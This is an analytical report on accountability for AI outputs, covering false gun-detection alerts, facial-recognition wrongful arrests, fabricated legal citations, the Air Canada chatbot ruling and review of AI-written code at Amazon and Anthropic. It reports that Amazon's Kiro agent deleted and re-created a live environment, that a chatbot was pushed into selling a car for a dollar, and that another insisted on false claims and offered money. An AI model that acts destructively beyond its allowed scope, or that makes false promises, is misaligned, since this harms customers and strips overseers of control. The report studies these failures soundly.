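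Weeks later, another alert sent police to nearby Parkville High School. Staff relocated students while officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. If safety staff had validated that alert, the changes made after Kenwood could not have prevented the search, because the reviewers would have made the error.

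The lawsuit may resolve some of the questions about responsibility. The students are suing Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education and individual school and police officials. They want damages and a court order barring the schools from using gun-detection software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert* by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing them.

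Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for*, quotes the students' claim that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts. The school system says that it had a protocol and that staff needed to follow it. No court has ruled on the allegations. Both accounts could be partly right, since the school system had a procedure for its reviewers but apparently no effective one for the people who received the alert for awareness. The case could help establish whether a vendor is liable for a false alarm, the question in the title of Eberhart (2026), *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*.

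Allen's grandfather has said that race played a part. All four students are Black. The Inspector General found no bias in the software, which detects objects and doesn't take race into account. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which that finding doesn't cover.

### Face matches that became arrests

A principal who receives a gun alert has minutes to respond, but a detective with a face match often has days or weeks to check it. Police rules, such as the NYPD's procedure, commonly treat a match as only a lead, but detectives have arrested people on little more than a match.

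The Washington Post's investigation *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) examined 23 police departments with detailed records of their use of facial recognition. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people the software picked out, even though they had no independent evidence connecting those people to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

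The Post also counted at least eight people in the US whom police wrongfully arrested after a false match. It concluded that officers could probably have ruled out most of them with basic police work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. The figure of 15 out of 23 isn't a national rate, because departments that keep and release detailed records may differ from the rest. Police may also arrest the right person without independent evidence.

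In a case from Jacksonville Beach, Florida, one agency ran the search and another investigated the crime. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran an image of the man through its software, which gave a 93% match to Robert Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away. Witnesses then picked Dillon from a set of photographs. He was arrested in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

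A score of 93% measures how similar the software found two images. It is easy to misread as a 93% chance that Dillon was the man, but a stranger can also look very similar. Imagine a search of 10 million photographs in which one innocent person in a million scores above 93%. The search would produce about ten innocent people. If the culprit's photograph is also in the collection and scores above 93%, each of the 11 people has about a one in 11 chance of being him. If his photograph isn't in the collection, all ten are innocent. The agency that runs the search is better placed to know this than the detective who receives a name and a percentage, so the agency has to include an explanation with the score.

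In September 2023, software at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed his driving licence to the police officer who came, but the officer arrested him for trespassing. Fingerprints taken at the jail showed that he was not the banned man, and Killinger sued.

The officer in Reno had better evidence of identity than the software's match, because Killinger was standing in front of him with a government document. Fake licences exist, so some doubt was reasonable, but the officer could have checked the licence against state records before making an arrest. The Jacksonville Beach investigators had a harder task because they had never met the man they were judging. In both cases, the casino or the sheriff's office could produce a match without having to answer for the arrest, and the police officers who did have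 to answer for it had not seen how the search worked.

### How a line-up can repeat the software's mistake

Detectives often try to confirm a match by showing a witness the suspect's photograph alongside others. If the software picked out an innocent man because he looks like the culprit, the witness may pick him out for the same reason, as in the example of the New York shopkeeper.

The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose half of a department's matches are correct, each line-up has six photographs, and a witness picks out a guilty suspect 80% of the time.

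| How the suspect came to police attention | Chance that a witness picks an innocent suspect | Chance that a suspect is guilty once picked |
|---|---|---|
| A tip unrelated to his appearance | 1 in 6 | 83% |
| A face match | 60% | 57% |

In the first row, the innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people do, so a witness who guesses picks him one time in six. In the second row, he is the closest lookalike, so the witness's choice raises the chance of guilt only from 50% to 57%, although the witness may be just as confident in both cases. The 60% is invented, and the true figure would depend on the witness's memory and on how carefully the detective chose the other photographs.

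The line-up that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit was even weaker. In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola store. The Michigan State Police ran an image from the store's video through facial recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving licence photograph as a possible match. Detroit police then showed six photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams. She had not been in the store during the theft and had only watched the video, so she made much the same comparison as the software had, using the same poor image.

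Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

Detectives can reduce the problem by choosing other photographs of people who resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does, and by asking an officer who doesn't know which photograph is the suspect's to run the line-up. Neither step helps much if the suspect and the culprit look nearly identical. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as a fingerprint, a payment record or the location of the suspect's phone, can distinguish them.

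### Detroit's stricter rules

Detroit now forbids the sequence that led to Williams's arrest. Under the June 2024 settlement of his lawsuit, the police may not arrest someone solely because of a face match, or a match followed directly by a line-up. They also may not put someone in a line-up solely because of a match. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.

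The settlement also requires training, and an audit of cases since 2017 in which the police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit is valuable because someone arrested by mistake may never have learned that software was involved.

The rule about line-ups is better than a general instruction to corroborate a match, because it specifies one kind of corroboration that isn't enough by itself. It will also make the police miss some correct identifications. If a victim saw her attacker clearly but the police have no fingerprints, phone records or other evidence, a detective with a correct match can't show her the photograph. The number of identifications missed depends on how often other evidence exists.

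Counts of searches and leads show how much the police use the software, not whether the rules work. A fall in leads could mean that examiners have become more careful or that detectives are asking for fewer searches. To judge the rules, Detroit would need to record how many leads other evidence later confirmed, how many it ruled out and how many remained unresolved.

### A mistaken arrest in New York

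The New York police department says it has never arrested anyone solely because of a facial recognition result. The case of Trevis Williams, who is not related to the Williams in the Detroit case, bears on that claim. According to an August 2025 report in The New York Times, a woman in Manhattan told police in February that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. Detectives ran a facial recognition search on an image from grainy video and received several possible matches, including Williams. They put his photograph in a line-up, and the woman picked him out.

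Williams was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. His phone's location data put him about 12 miles away at the time. Police arrested him in April, and he spent more than two days in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

Williams was in the line-up because of the match, and the other available facts suggested he was not the culprit. If any second item of evidence counts, the department can accurately say that it didn't arrest him solely because of the match, since the victim also identified him. The same arrest would probably still have broken Detroit's rule.

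### Sound tool, careless officers?

Police leaders usually blame mistaken arrests on the investigation. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she didn't commit. Facial recognition software had matched her face, and the victim had picked her from a line-up. After she sued, police chief James White blamed poor investigative work, not the technology.

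He had a good case. A search that returns a lookalike has served its purpose as a lead, provided that someone then checks it. Woodruff's pregnancy alone should have made detectives doubt the match, because the victim had not described a visibly pregnant woman. White's predecessor, James Craig, had said in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it alone. His estimate was rough, but it shows that the department's leaders knew a match needed checking.

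The defence is weaker as a reason to leave the system alone. If most of the departments in the Post's sample skipped the same step, a police chief should expect officers to skip it again. Omnilert and the Baltimore County schools similarly argued that the software had worked and people had not followed the procedure. Kelleher, in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun, US teenagers’ lawsuit*, quotes one of the students' lawyers blaming people who let AI "substitute for their judgment". All of them may be right about the individual mistake, but an organisation also chooses who receives an alert, what the message shows and what evidence an officer needs before acting.

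Nobody has published reliable national figures on how many face matches lead to correct arrests, so the known mistakes are hard to interpret. Eight wrongful arrests would be 0.8% of 1,000 arrests that followed a match, but only 0.016% of 50,000. Eight is also a minimum, because a wrongly accused person may plead guilty to get out of jail, and the Post reported in 2024 that police often didn't tell defendants they had used facial recognition.

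A police department could check how its detectives use facial recognition matches by taking a random sample of 200 that examiners had sent them in cases now closed. Someone outside the investigating unit would look for evidence that didn't depend on the suspect's face. Arrests and convictions wouldn't be enough, because both can rest on a contaminated line-up. The sample should include matches that led nowhere, since a detective who quickly rules out an innocent lookalike has used the lead properly.

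## When unreviewed drafts and chatbot answers go out in an organisation's name

A court order can stop a state from enforcing a law only after a judge signs it, even if the wording is the same as in the draft. Other people may then rely on the text without repeating the work behind it, and they know who must answer for its mistakes. Publishing an unsigned text through an official channel, such as a company's website, has much the same effect.

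Software can now produce text that looks ready to sign before anyone has checked it. Courts have dealt with this problem more often than most organisations, and they have written down what a person commits to by signing.

### What a lawyer's signature covers

The American Bar Association, which writes model rules for US lawyers, applied those rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Before filing AI-assisted work in court, a lawyer must review its analysis and citations and correct any errors. For other work, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts, for example, may not need to read every contract it later summarises. Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their staff follow professional rules when they use it. The opinion is advisory, and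 each state decides which rules bind its lawyers.

The High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) sets a stricter standard for legal research in England and Wales. Lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on research that someone else did with AI, must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the official database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. Managing partners and heads of chambers must take practical measures to ensure that everyone under them understands these duties, and in future cases the court may ask whether they did.

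In the first of the judgment's two cases, a trainee barrister wrote a claim against a London council over temporary housing and cited five cases that don't exist. She denied using AI, and the court did not establish where the cases came from. The law centre that had instructed her did not normally check barristers' citations. When the council's solicitor pointed out the problem, the barrister drafted a dismissive reply. The solicitor in charge at the law centre approved it without finding out whether the cases existed. His only instruction was to change "I" and "me" to "we", which made it the law centre's reply.

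The barrister and the law centre each had to pay the council £2,000, and the High Court referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. It found that the paralegal who sent the reply was not to blame, because she had passed every concern to the two people responsible and followed their instructions.

In the second case, a man claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank did his own legal research, partly with AI, and his solicitor used it without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that don't exist. One invented judgment was attributed to the judge deciding the application. A barrister had also seen the documents and advised against the application. The court did not refer him to his regulator, partly because he had not put the documents before the court.

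The Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), an immigration decision dated November 2025, extends this reasoning to supervisors. A supervisor who misses false citations in a junior's work is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses them in their own, because the supervisor has also failed to help the junior develop. The tribunal's claim form for judicial review now requires the legal representative to sign a statement that every authority cited exists, can be found using the citation given and supports the point it is cited for.

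A signed statement shows only that someone approved the document. In one Upper Tribunal case, a solicitor's name appeared on the old form beside a declaration that its contents were true. He told the judges that a colleague had completed the form and signed it in his name, but he couldn't say which colleague. He offered to show them a spreadsheet of who had worked on each case, but it had no entry for this one.

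### How many filings contain fabrications

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 AI hallucination cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He counts court and tribunal decisions, not filings. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) includes a case if the court found or implied that a party relied on content that AI had made up. Charlotin also uses his judgement to decide whether to include some cases in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

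The database therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, and those that a judge noticed but didn't mention. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts suspected as well as confirmed cases, so its total of 100 isn't directly comparable.

The number of decisions fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had added 117 by late November. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. The total is small beside the millions of documents lawyers file each year. But the count could also have fallen because judges have stopped remarking on a familiar problem, and recent filings may not have reached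 a decision yet.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes the problem as accelerating, because US courts had 574 cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Quarterly totals could still have fallen during 2026 while staying well above those of the year before.

The same article reports that LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, analysed 3,609 individual errors. About 53% were citations to cases that don't exist, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. People without a lawyer were involved in 60% of the US cases. Rules for supervisors can't help them, because nobody has the job of checking what they file.

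### Two court orders that skipped review

Judges' own staff make the same mistakes. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that misquoted state law, mentioned people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chair, asked both judges whether AI was responsible, and they replied in October.

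Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued his opinion on 30 June in a shareholders' lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. A law student intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research. Neals said in a statement quoted by FedScoop that the intern acted "without authorization, without disclosure", and against the policies of his chambers and the law school. He attributed the opinion's release to human error and wrote that he withdrew it as soon as his chambers learned of the problem.

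Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had issued his order on 20 July, temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes in schools. In his letter, Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order by bringing together information from the case's public record. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled* reports that the court published an early draft that had not gone through the several stages of review his chambers normally require. Wingate said this draft "should have never been docketed", meaning entered in the official record.

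Both judges had signed the rulings, according to The Washington Times (2025). A Reuters report carried by TribLive confirms that neither ruling had been through its chambers' usual review. The signature was supposed to follow that review but evidently didn't depend on it. In each chambers, someone could put a draft on the public record without showing that anyone had checked the citations.

Neals had banned generative AI in his chambers, while Wingate had no rule about it. The ban made it clear that the intern had exceeded their role, but it protected the litigants no better than the lack of a rule did in Wingate's case. A ban does not stop an intern who hides the use of a tool, and nobody carried out the review that could have caught the errors.

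In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley calls on the federal judiciary to formally regulate AI use*, Senator Grassley argues that it doesn't matter which member of staff made the mistake in a judge's order, since a lawyer couldn't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. He is right that the judge must answer for the order, but the judge still needs to know who used the tool and which step they missed to fix the process.

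Neals put his AI policy in writing and strengthened his review process. Particle News' *Judges acknowledge AI driven errors in court orders after Grassley inquiry*, a news summary, reports that Wingate now requires an independent second review and printed copies of the cases cited in each final draft. The printed copies are the better change because a second reviewer may trust the first, whereas nobody can print a nonexistent case from a legal database.

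The source of the copies matters. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, the court ordered two lawyers to produce the decisions they had cited. They submitted what looked like copies, but Charlotin records that ChatGPT had generated those too.

### A consultancy report that a government accepted

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report examined the rules and software the government uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that don't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

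Deloitte had put its name to the report, and the department had accepted it and published it on a government website, so a reader could reasonably have assumed that both had checked it. Neither caught the false references before publication, although a search for the titles would have given reason to doubt them.

The department published a corrected version in October, with a disclosure that the team had used a generative AI model, GPT-4o, through a system the department had licensed. The new version listed 127 references, down from 141. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references had been wrong and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, but kept the rest.

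The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Rudge objected that in places several new references had replaced a single false one, which suggested to him that the original claims had not rested on any particular evidence. His objection is serious because a corrected footnote is enough when a consultant has read a study and miscopied its title, but not when software wrote the claim and added a reference the claim wasn't based on. In that case, the consultant has to check whether the claim is true. The recommendations may still be sound, but the new footnotes alone can't show that.

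### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

A customer reading an answer on a company's website is usually less likely to spot an error than a judge or a government department. The best-known ruling on such an error is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that the airline offered reduced fares to bereaved travellers, and that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel.

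Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered a C$200 voucher, which Moffatt turned down.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

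It decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, a form of liability for careless false statements. The reasoning had five steps:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling him a service.
2. The chatbot's statement was inaccurate.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

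The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, and a larger claim with better evidence from the airline could end differently. For example, Air Canada referred to its contract terms but didn't give the tribunal the relevant part.

### When a promise binds the company

The tribunal held Air Canada liable for a careless statement and did not need to decide whether the chatbot had the power to make a deal. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can bind an organisation without permission if the organisation's own conduct led someone to reasonably believe the agent had permission. For example, a shop that puts a person in its uniform behind the counter may have to honour a discount that person was not allowed to give.

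The two routes can lead to different sums. Suppose a phone company's sales chatbot offers a £600 phone for £100, and a customer accepts and spends £20 travelling to collect it. If the company is liable only for a careless misstatement, she can recover the £20 she lost by believing it. If the chatbot's offer binds the company, she can have the phone for £100 or claim the £500 difference. In Moffatt's case the distinction hardly mattered, because the award was roughly what the airline would have paid if it had kept the promise.

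Apparent authority has to come from the organisation, so an agent can't create it by claiming to have it. A chatbot's statement "I can approve your refund" is weak evidence of authority on its own. A page headed "Claim a refund", with a button to accept the chatbot's offer, is much stronger evidence because the company chose to present the chatbot that way.

The customer's belief must also be reasonable. In December 2023 a man told a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with whatever he said, then got it to agree to sell him a large Chevrolet for a dollar. The dealer did not honour the deal, and no court considered it. Someone who has dictated a chatbot's answer would struggle to show that he trusted it.

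The law of agency also presents a technical obstacle, because it developed for people and companies, and a chatbot is neither. A court can avoid this obstacle by treating the software as a tool and its offer as the company's own. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows automated systems to form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. An unreviewed promise may therefore bind the company.

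Rulings on promises made by chatbots remain rare, but the Hangzhou Internet Court in China publicised one in January 2026. A user had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and received false information about its campus. When he objected, the chatbot replied that the information was correct and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI system can't itself make a legally binding declaration, that the developer had not authorised the offer, and that the user had no good reason to treat it as the company's promise. The developer had displayed warnings about errors, and the user had not proved any loss.

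It makes sense to expect more of a company when its chatbot describes the company's own terms, because the company can correct the answer and the customer usually has no better source. Air Canada wrote its own fare policy, sold the tickets and put the chatbot on its site to answer questions about both. The Hangzhou developer, by contrast, had no control over the university's campuses and was not selling places there.

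Some companies lose customers and give refunds over a wrong AI answer without any legal ruling against them. In April 2025 an AI support agent for the code editor Cursor, which signed its emails "Sam", wrongly told a user that company policy limited a subscription to one device. Other users cancelled their subscriptions after reading about the answer online. The company apologised, refunded the user who had received the answer and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

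### Which remedy would have stopped which case

The usual proposals are to disclose the use of AI, require someone to check every citation, and limit what a chatbot may promise. Each would have worked in different cases.

| Case | Disclosure of AI use | Mandatory citation check | Limit on promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| London housing claim | Unlikely, since the barrister denied using AI | Yes, all five cases were missing from the official database | Not relevant |
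| Claim against the Qatari bank | Perhaps, if it had made the solicitor suspicious | Yes for the 18 invented cases; the others needed reading | Not relevant |
| Neals and Wingate | Not by itself, and the intern hid the use of ChatGPT | Yes, if nobody could publish the ruling without it | Not relevant |
| Deloitte | Perhaps, if it had led the department to check | Yes for the false references, but not for weak claims | Not relevant |
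| Air Canada | No, a label would not have corrected the rule | No, although the linked page contradicted the answer | Yes |
| Hangzhou | No, the developer had already displayed warnings | No | Yes for the offer of money, but not for the false information |

Disclosure depends on the honesty of the person who used AI, who has the most reason to hide it. It works better when the organisation knows it is using AI, as Cursor did, because it can label the answers automatically. But a disclaimer can leave the customer worse off. If an airline writes "answers may be wrong" under its chatbot, a court may decide that the customer was unreasonable to rely on the answer, and the customer then bears the cost of a mistake that only the airline can fix.

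Checking that each citation exists is quick and would find the largest group of errors in LawDistrict's analysis. If each check took two minutes, the solicitor in the Qatari bank case could have checked all 45 citations in an hour and a half and would have found the 18 that were invented. Reading the other 27 for 15 minutes each would have taken almost seven hours more. But reading is the only way to catch a real case that doesn't support the argument, and misdescriptions and false quotations make up nearly half the errors in the analysis.

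The wording of the rule affects what lawyers check. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 so that filers must verify that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer in a hurry might think this only requires getting the names and numbers right. The Upper Tribunal's form is clearer because the signer must also state that each authority supports the point it is cited for. Either rule would be stronger if the signer had to use a personal login, so that a colleague couldn't sign for them, and attach the relevant page of each case, so that a judge could see what they had read.

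The safest limit for a chatbot is to let it quote the current policy but not describe exceptions or promise money in its own words. Air Canada's chatbot would then have shown Moffatt the rule against claims after travel. But some customers would have to wait for an employee to answer a question that the chatbot would usually have got right.

For small sums, a company might spend less by honouring its chatbot's mistakes than by having employees answer every question. Suppose an airline's chatbot answers 50,000 questions about refunds a month and gets 1% of them wrong, and one in ten of the customers it misleads loses C$650. Compensating those 50 customers would cost C$32,500 a month, while having employees answer every question at C$3 each would cost C$150,000. The airline could let the chatbot answer and promise to honour anything it says about refunds up to C$1,000.

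That only works if customers claim. If 10 of the 50 complain and the other 40 assume they misunderstood, the airline pays C$6,500 and has little reason to improve the chatbot. It could search its chat records for the same wrong answer and contact the people who received it. The approach also doesn't suit losses that money can't repair, such as when a claimant misses an appeal deadline because a benefits office's chatbot gave the wrong date. The office would have to accept the late appeal, but its staff may have no power to do so if the law sets the deadline.

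## Who may act on AI-written code and research at software companies and AI laboratories

A faulty code change can affect more customers than a chatbot's wrong answer, which misleads only those who ask that question. Because a faulty change can stop every customer from paying, software companies have long divided the power to change their live systems among several roles.

### How a code change reaches customers

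Speeding up an online shop's checkout page, for example, normally involves four roles, and an agent can do some or all of the work in each.

| Role | What the role may do | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Write the change and propose it as a pull request | Write and test the whole change |
| Reviewer | Ask for corrections, and approve or reject the change | Point out defects; the company decides whether its approval counts |
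| Code owner | Give the extra approval needed for certain files, such as those that calculate prices | Advise the owner, who is usually a named person or team |
| Deployer | Release the merged code to live systems, and reverse the release if something breaks | Start the release, watch for errors and reverse it |

Merged code doesn't reach customers until it is deployed. At many companies, software deploys it automatically, so the reviewer or code owner makes the last human decision.

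Releasing a change gradually limits the damage from a bad approval. If a shop takes 200,000 orders a day and a fault blocks them all for 15 minutes, it loses about 2,080 orders. If only 1% of customers have the new version, it loses about 21. Gradual release works whether a person or an agent wrote the code, as long as the fault shows up quickly.

If the same agent writes and approves a change, there is no separation of duties. Having a second agent review the change is better, but if both run on the same model, they may misunderstand the same requirement. The company also needs a person to approve any change to the tests, the list of code owners or the release settings, because an agent that could edit those files alone could indirectly approve its own work.

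Some engineers can bypass all four roles because they have direct access to live systems, which they need for urgent repairs. An agent that uses such an engineer's login has the same access.

### The December 2025 interruption at Amazon

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), what they spend, was interrupted. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to that report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to "delete and re-create the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people.

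Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It called the event extremely limited, affecting one service in one region, and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also said the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident was entirely false.

AWS said that its Kiro coding tool requests authorisation by default before it acts, and that users choose which actions it may take (CRN, *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). In a comment quoted by longform.social, AWS also said that the role of the engineer involved in the outage had broader permissions than expected.

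The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records largely compatible accounts from the Financial Times and Amazon. The Financial Times described what the agent did, while Amazon explained why its access controls didn't stop it. Amazon's explanation leaves out whether the engineer approved the deletion or had let Kiro proceed without asking. If the engineer approved it, the approval step worked but the review failed, whereas if Kiro could proceed without asking, there was no approval step.

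Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But an engineer might hold excessive permissions for years without using them, because she knows that deleting a live environment is drastic. In Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, Forrester analyst Brent Ellis similarly argues that people act with an understanding of the wider system, while an AI uses whatever resources it can reach to achieve its goal. A company should therefore recheck an engineer's permissions before letting an agent use them, even if the engineer's use of them has never caused trouble.

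Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, so causing such an interruption now probably takes two people instead of one. The rule also applies to engineers who don't use AI.

### The sign-off rule that Amazon denies

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business had called a meeting about a series of outages. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that they affected many systems or customers, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026).

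The newspaper also obtained an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that the site's availability "has not been good recently". Under the rule the newspaper reported, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* points out that Amazon already had ordinary code review, so the rule added a separate approval for AI-assisted work.

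Amazon denied having such a rule when Fortune asked about it. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, sets out the company's reply.

| Question | Financial Times account | Amazon's reply to Fortune |
|---|---|---|
| What was the meeting for? | A "deep dive" into the outages | A regular weekly review of operations |
| Did AI contribute? | AI-assisted changes were a factor in a trend of incidents | Only one incident involved AI, and none involved AI-written code |
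| Must a senior engineer approve AI-assisted changes? | Yes, for junior and mid-level engineers | No |

CNBC reported that someone had removed the reference to AI from the memo before the meeting, according to Tech Brew. A manager might remove a claim because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, so the deletion doesn't show whether the reference was accurate. The reported rule also remains disputed. Treadwell may have announced it and Amazon may then have dropped it or applied it to only one team, but that is speculation.

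### What a senior reviewer adds, and what it costs

The idea is worth assessing whether or not Amazon adopted it. A senior engineer may know things that a junior engineer doesn't and that aren't in the files the agent read, such as that the checkout code also produces invoices, or that someone tried the same change two years ago and it failed. The senior engineer is also usually better placed to refuse a change that a manager wants released that day.

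The main drawback of senior review is the time it takes. In a hypothetical department, 10 senior engineers review the work of 40 junior and mid-level engineers, who each submit five AI-assisted changes a week. At 20 minutes per review, the 200 changes take about 67 hours, or 6.7 hours per senior engineer. If AI doubles the number of changes, each senior engineer spends more than 13 hours a week on reviews. They may start approving changes without reading them closely, as reviewers seem to have done at the company He and colleagues studied.

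The reported rule would also sort changes by whether engineers used AI and by their rank, which are poor guides to what could go wrong. A junior engineer would need senior approval to correct a help page with AI, but a senior engineer could rewrite the payment code with AI and need only ordinary review. It is unclear what counts as AI-assisted. An engineer might ask an AI to find a bug and then type the correction herself. If admitting this meant a two-day wait, she would have a reason not to mention it, and the company would lose information it needs to trace faults.

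It would be better to require a code owner's approval for changes to files where a mistake could do serious harm, whether a person or an AI wrote the change. If 30 of the 200 weekly changes affect such files and each gets an hour of review, the department would spend 30 hours of senior time on them. That is less than half as much senior time in total, but three times as long on each of these changes. The other 170 would still get ordinary review and a gradual release. Some would cause trouble anyway, since a change to a file that looks harmless can break something elsewhere.

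A blanket rule requiring senior approval makes sense for a short period. After several outages, a company may not know which changes are dangerous, and applying the rule for a month would give it time to find out. The rule should have an expiry date so that the approval queue doesn't become permanent.

The reported rule probably wouldn't have prevented the December interruption. According to the Financial Times, Kiro used an engineer's permissions to act on a live environment. Approving code before it is merged doesn't control such actions.

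### Code that Claude writes and reviews

AI laboratories have given agents more of the work of writing code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before it launched Claude Code in February 2025.

The figure counts lines of code merged into live systems. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that other software generated. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

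The number of lines matters more directly for review. An engineer who spent 45 minutes a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need six hours a day to read eight times as much at the same speed. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a useful result for a check that takes little staff time. But Anthropic says its engineers wrote that code, so the test doesn't show how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote. Anthropic also gives no figure for false alarms, and engineers may learn to ignore a reviewer that often raises them.

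The share of code an AI writes doesn't show how closely anyone checked it. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Reading 800 fixes for ten minutes each would take about 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. With so many similar fixes, a reviewer could reasonably test them all, read a random sample, and look more closely at any that differed from the rest.

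### Research that a model leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic said it used its own models to make the ratings.

Those ratings could be too high or too low, and a model may misjudge the same features of the work every time. Anthropic could check the ratings by having researchers classify a random sample without seeing the model's answers, then reporting how often the researchers and the model agreed.

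Another measure in *When AI builds itself* shows how much such results depend on the cases chosen. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These results support using Claude for a second opinion, but they are weak grounds for letting it choose every next step.

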